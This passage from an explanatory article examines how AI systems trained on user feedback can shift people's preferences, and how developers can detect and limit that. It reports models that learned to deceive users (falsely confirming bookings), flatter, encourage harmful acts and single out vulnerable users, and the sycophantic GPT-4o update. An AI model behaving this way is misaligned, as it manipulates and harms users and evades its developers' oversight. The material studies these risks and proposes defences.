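A slow tracker could therefore remove the incentive to change Bob from a policy trained on short conversations. This argument applies only if the policy's training, or the selection between policies, depends on the tracker's updates. If the developer freezes the reward model during each training run and doesn't select between versions by later approval, the policy can't be rewarded for changing Bob, however fast the tracker is.

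Fast tracking is useful because people can also recover from drift the system causes. If a friend talks Bob out of his new beliefs, a slow reward model may keep rewarding conspiracy theories for months or years, and a policy trained on it will keep steering him back toward them. A slow tracker also serves people badly after changes unrelated to the system, and it delays the first sign that something has gone wrong.

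The case for a fast tracker seems stronger, because lowering the switching rate gives so little protection. When the experts predict 0.8 and 0.2, cutting the rate from 0.0004 to 0.00004 moves the break-even horizon only from 29 steps to 36. Training the policy on slightly longer conversations would cancel that protection. Much longer lags require near-identical experts or uninformative data, and a developer wouldn't choose either for safety. Keeping the policy from benefiting when the tracker updates would protect Bob better than slowing the tracker down.

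## Detecting and limiting drift the system causes

The examples so far show why an AI system might change what people want. Evidence that real systems do this is harder to find, partly because approval is easy to mistake for preference. For example, someone may give a flattering answer a thumbs up without any change in what they want.

### Systems that learn to win approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model held short conversations with users played by other language models, and the researchers trained it on the users' ratings. They continued until the ratings stopped improving. The model's behaviour got worse in all four settings:

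- As a therapist, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when a user wanted to hear that.
- As a booking assistant with a faulty booking tool, it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- As an adviser to people considering something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

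This took only a few rounds, with conversations of one or two exchanges. When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no difference.

Countermeasures were only partly effective. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to change the behaviour but improved the model's test results. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but the booking assistant then learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can teach a model to seek approval. It doesn't show that people's preferences change, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react.

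Later work disagrees about how much feedback contributes to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training makes sycophancy worse when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examines three families of open models at each stage of training and concludes that sycophancy arises mainly before preference training begins. Both can be right, since feedback may amplify sycophancy that was already present. A developer therefore can't conclude from a model's sycophancy alone that user feedback caused it.

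In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. In a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

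The GPT-4o episode shows that real users' approval can push a model in a direction its developer doesn't want. OpenAI's account contains no measurements of whether users' preferences changed afterwards.

### Experiments on changing people's views

To find out whether chatbots can change people, researchers have randomly assigned people to different conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,160 people used one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other was unmodified, but some of its users also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question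 about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is reassuring about quiet political persuasion, though the effect presumably depends on how often the subject comes up. Attitudes to the AI itself may be easier to shift. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to spend five minutes sharing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

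People gave those answers straight after the conversation, so Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day and randomly assigned the type of topic. These are the shares who said they would choose AI to discuss personal issues:

| Daily topic | Before | After 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
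| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

The rise among people assigned personal topics was 12.8 points larger than the change among those assigned non-personal ones. However, the groups already differed by 11 points at the start, more than chance would normally produce in groups of about 330. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled are in the analysis, and uneven dropout may have made the groups less comparable. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences and still found significant differences. The answers also show only what people said they would do.

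*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Fifty-three people rated the immorality of various actions from 1 to 9, then discussed some with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement and others with a neutral one. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating for actions they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the persuasive conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Ratings in the neutral condition didn't change significantly.

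The persuasive chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to move by chance. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so its average could stay steady even if individual ratings moved this way. Teng and colleagues report that separate analyses ruled out chance as the explanation for the shift.

| Evidence | What changed | Does it show lasting change? |
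|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | No, only approval |
| GPT-4o update | Real users' ratings | No, only approval |
| Kalla | Political attitudes | A very small effect over eight weeks |
| Shi and colleagues, five-minute chats | Stated choice of AI or human | No, measured immediately |
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | Stated choice of AI or human | A change over a month, with no later follow-up |
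| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements | Yes, for two weeks in a small sample |

Chatbots can therefore change some preferences for at least a few weeks. None of these experiments shows the full loop, in which a chatbot trained on a reward model changes people's preferences and their new choices then change the reward model, so a developer has to test for that directly.

### Testing with a withheld group

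The most direct test is to withhold the new system from a random group of users. The withheld group shows how preferences would have changed anyway, through news, fashion or growing older. Its members could go without AI altogether, but it is usually more practical to give them the previous version of the system, as Kalla gave some participants an unmodified chatbot. The test then measures the effect of the update rather than of AI in general. It could go as follows:

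1. Randomly assign users to the new system or the old one. Assign whole households or teams together if their members influence each other.
2. Ask both groups to judge the same fixed response pairs before the test starts, with the same wording throughout.
3. Keep the groups separate for as long as the suspected change would take, which may be months.
4. Ask them to judge the pairs again. Run an identical tracker for each user on the same number of comparisons.
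5. Analyse everyone in the group they started in, including people who stopped using the system.
6. Give both groups the same system for a few weeks and repeat the comparisons. If the difference persists, it is more than a passing reaction.

Suppose each group has 1,000 users, and during the test the tracker switches experts for 12% of the exposed users and 5% of the withheld ones. The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6 to 9.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 100 users in each group, the interval would run from −0.7 to 14.7. A developer needs about 245 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

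If the groups are otherwise comparable, the 120 switches observed under the new system are about 70 more than the old one would have caused. The test can't identify which users switched only because of the new system, but their share lies between 7% and 12%. It is 7% if everyone who would have switched under the old system also switched under the new one, and 12% if none of them did.

Before concluding that preferences changed, the developer should check that the tracker had equal numbers of comparisons from withheld and exposed users, as step 4 specifies. With a switching rate of 0.0004, fixed share could make a false switch as often as once in 2,500 comparisons. If withheld users supplied 128 comparisons each and exposed users supplied 320, false switches could appear in 5% of withheld users and 12% of exposed users. The developer should also compare the answers to the fixed pairs directly,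 in case people have moved to a preference that no expert in the pool represents.

The direction of the switches matters as well as the number. If 5% of each group switched, but all the exposed users who switched moved towards a reward model that favours flattery, the overall rates would hide the effect. A system can also keep preferences from changing. If 5% of withheld users switched but only 1% of exposed users did, that would be evidence of lock-in.

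Drift is hardest to detect when it affects only a small minority. If the system raised the share of users who switch from 5% to 7%, the developer would need about 2,200 users per group to detect the change. If it raised the share to only 6%, they would need about 8,100. In one experiment, Williams and colleagues' models harmed only a 2% minority, so a test large enough to detect effects on the average user may be far too small to detect harm to the people most at risk. It helps to recruit extra users from groups that seem vulnerable and analyse them separately.

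OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update also used a small group of users, but it measured whether they liked the new model. A system that had shifted its users' preferences toward its own responses would do well on that measure. In the withheld-group test, both groups judge the same responses, so satisfaction with the new system doesn't count as success.

### Predicting preferences under another system

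Sometimes a developer has no withheld group, or wants a warning before exposing anyone to a recommender. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) predict how preferences would develop under a recommender before anyone has used it. They use a hidden Markov model like those described earlier, except that the probability of moving between states depends on what the recommender shows.

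If the developer knows those probabilities, the prediction for one user works like this:

1. Use the forward algorithm on the user's past choices to estimate their current state.
2. Let the new recommender decide what to show next.
3. Simulate the user's choice, then update the state using the probabilities for that content.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to simulate a possible future, and average over many such futures.

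Take a user whose past choices imply a 20% chance that they now prefer agreeable answers to candid ones. Under a flattering system, a person who prefers candour has a 10% chance each week of coming to prefer agreement, and a person who prefers agreement has a 2% chance of changing back. Under a neutral system, the probabilities are the other way round. After one week, the chance that the user prefers agreement is

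0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 27.6% under the flattering system

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 19.6% under the neutral one

After ten weeks, the figures are 66% and 18%. Both predictions start from the same history, so the difference between them is the estimated effect of the system.

Nobody knows these probabilities, so Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a transformer to predict them from records of what users saw and chose. The transformer outputs probabilities for the user's next preferences, and a formula for how people choose converts these into a predicted choice. The researchers have to assume that formula, much as a reward model assumes Bradley–Terry. In their simulation, the transformer predicted preferences almost as well as a method that knew the true dynamics.

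They then needed a standard for judging the predicted changes. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was what they call natural preference shifts, meaning the changes that would occur if the recommender showed content at random. They trained penalised recommenders to choose items that users would value under their current, initial and natural preferences, with equal weight on each. These are the total values of the items users chose, with full knowledge of the simulated users:

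| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender shifted users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, and users ended up choosing items they would originally have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced current engagement by 30%. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because the penalised recommenders were designed to maximise it.

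When the researchers used the learned model instead of full knowledge, it still ranked the recommenders correctly. But it overestimated the manipulative one's value under natural preferences, giving 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. A developer who used such a model to decide whether a system was safe enough, rather than which of two was safer, could make a serious mistake.

The researchers designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from manipulation, and real users are more complicated. Random content is also a poor stand-in for the absence of a chatbot, since nobody would use one that gave random answers. A withheld group is a better standard where one exists. The developer can also use it to test the model, by predicting how the group's preferences will change and then checking.

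### Eight answers to whose preferences count

Even a perfect prediction doesn't determine which preferences a system should serve. In the 2024 paper that introduced the DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. The table applies them to Bob, whom the system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and to the man who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it permits | Where it fails |
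|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Influence that raises later approval enough | Converts Bob if the horizon is longer than two steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Any influence they end up approving of | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Whatever they first wanted | Locks in Bob's views if he starts as a conspiracy theorist |
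| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Following changes that would have happened anyway | Gives no credit for improving on them, and still makes the man a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment | Help that leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step at a time | Influence that wins immediate approval | Chooses clickbait, and can't plan for long-term benefits |
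| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Whatever that version values | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Influence that every version finds at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to optimizing final reward, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Training against a frozen reward model is closer to optimizing initial reward. If the policy keeps training while a tracker updates the reward, the objective is closer to real-time reward.

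ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, rules out any policy that some version of the person would consider worse than inaction, then picks a remaining policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Each of the other seven can produce a system that some version of the person would rather didn't exist. But ParetoUD's protection is very restrictive. For Bob it permits only inaction, which seems right, but it also stops the AI trainer from nudging Diana to exercise, because she dislikes the nudge while she is tired. Constrained real-time reward permits only inaction in most of the researchers' examples.

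Comparisons also give a practical reason to avoid the real-time reward and final reward objectives. As Bob's example showed, comparisons don't reveal the constant that determines whether one version of him is better off than another. That constant affects these two objectives because the system's actions determine which version judges. It doesn't affect the other six, which either fix the judge in advance or compare options separately for each version.

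A developer with a withheld group can approximate natural-shift reward by running the tracker on that group's comparisons and training everyone's system on the result. The system then gains nothing by changing exposed users, as long as they don't influence the withheld ones. If 5% of users are withheld and all users together supply 1,000 comparisons a day, a detection lag of 500 comparisons grows from half a day to ten days, which is a small delay for a company that retrains its language model every three months. A larger drawback is that the system won't follow preferences that exposed users have acquired for good reasons.

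### Safeguards before a switch

Safeguards are easiest to add if the developer separates the tracker from the reward model used in training. The tracker can then follow people's choices at any speed, while the developer changes the training reward only after further checks. With this separation, the tracking bound covers the tracker but not the training reward.

A developer can require human review whenever a new expert gains most of the weight. Reviewers can look at examples of what people now prefer, and check whether the withheld group has switched too and whether the change began with an update to the system. For a pooled reward model, a two-week review is short compared with the average 45-day wait for retraining in the earlier example. With personal reward models, if a million users each have a tracker and 12% of the trackers switch, there would be 120,000 switches to review, so the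 developer would have to review samples or groups.

Reviewers also need the power to stop a release. OpenAI's testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to the favourable ratings. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user tests look good. This will probably delay some good updates.

As noted earlier, lowering the switching rate α gives little protection. Capping how fast the training reward can change gives more. If the reward's weights can move by at most 10 percentage points a week, a complete switch takes at least ten weeks, which gives people time to notice a problem. During the switch, a reward that moves steadily from an expert predicting 0.8 to one predicting 0.2 loses an average of about 0.26 nats more per comparison than the right expert would. The cap delays welcome changes as much as harmful ones,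 and a persistent influence can still change the reward completely.

Shorter training horizons rule out slow forms of influence, but models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to deceive in one or two exchanges. Harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly when the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, which they attribute to unstable training rather than to longer horizons being safer. In the recommender simulation, the long-term system did the most damage when there was no penalty, but stayed closest to users' initial and natural preferences when a penalty was added. Shortening the horizon also prevents a system from planning for benefits that take time, such as learning a language.

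An older reward model can also serve as a check. Suppose the current reward model gives a new answer a 90% chance of beating the previous system's answer, while last year's model gives it 20%. Either people's preferences have changed or one of the models is wrong, and a person should find out which. The developer should compare probabilities rather than raw scores, and should keep the check separate from the training reward. OpenAI believes that new signals in its GPT-4o update diluted the one that had been restraining sycophancy, and averaging an old reward model with a new one could dilute the old model's check in the same way.

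Running one more reward model takes little compute, but the older it gets, the more often it will flag legitimate changes. If the withheld group's preferences have also moved away from it, the developer can retire it. Keeping the older language model also helps because the developer can restore it quickly. OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about 24 hours, but a rollback doesn't undo changes the newer model has already made to people's preferences.

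### When influence is welcome

If developers treat every change the system causes as damage, they will make tutoring and therapy systems worse, because teaching and therapy are meant to change people. A student may come to love novels that once bored them, and a patient may stop wanting to avoid strangers. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even though he might otherwise have come to question them.

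One option, ParetoUD, permits influence only if every version of the person prefers it to inaction. It would allow a tutor that the student values before, during and after the course. But it would forbid the tutor if the student ever preferred having none, as many students do at some point.

People can also say in advance how they want to change. Someone who asks for help with a fear of strangers has given the system a goal that doesn't depend on how they feel after treatment. A DR-MDP can't represent this wish directly, because its reward functions score events rather than changes from one reward function to another. A developer can still record the goal and check progress against it. This approach covers only changes people can foresee, and they may want to withdraw their consent later.

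Another approach is to judge the means of influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more. Disclosure could therefore protect users from deliberate persuasion. But people may discount a good argument because of its source, so a smaller effect doesn't prove that the influence was illegitimate. If a system has learned from training on users' ratings to influence them, its developer may not know there is anything to disclose.

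Comparison with a withheld group can show that the system caused a change in preferences, but not whether the change is good, which can be hard to judge. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, after five minutes with an AI, people rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. Some may have discovered that they liked it, but the researchers worry that the same shift towards AI could draw people away from human company.

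The withheld users can also help answer that question, because random assignment makes their views a fair estimate of what the exposed users would have thought without the new system. The developer can describe the change to them and ask whether they would welcome it. Most people might accept Diana's exercise habit and reject Bob's conspiracy theories. These answers deserve less weight when people can appreciate a change only after going through it, as with the student who has yet to enjoy a novel.
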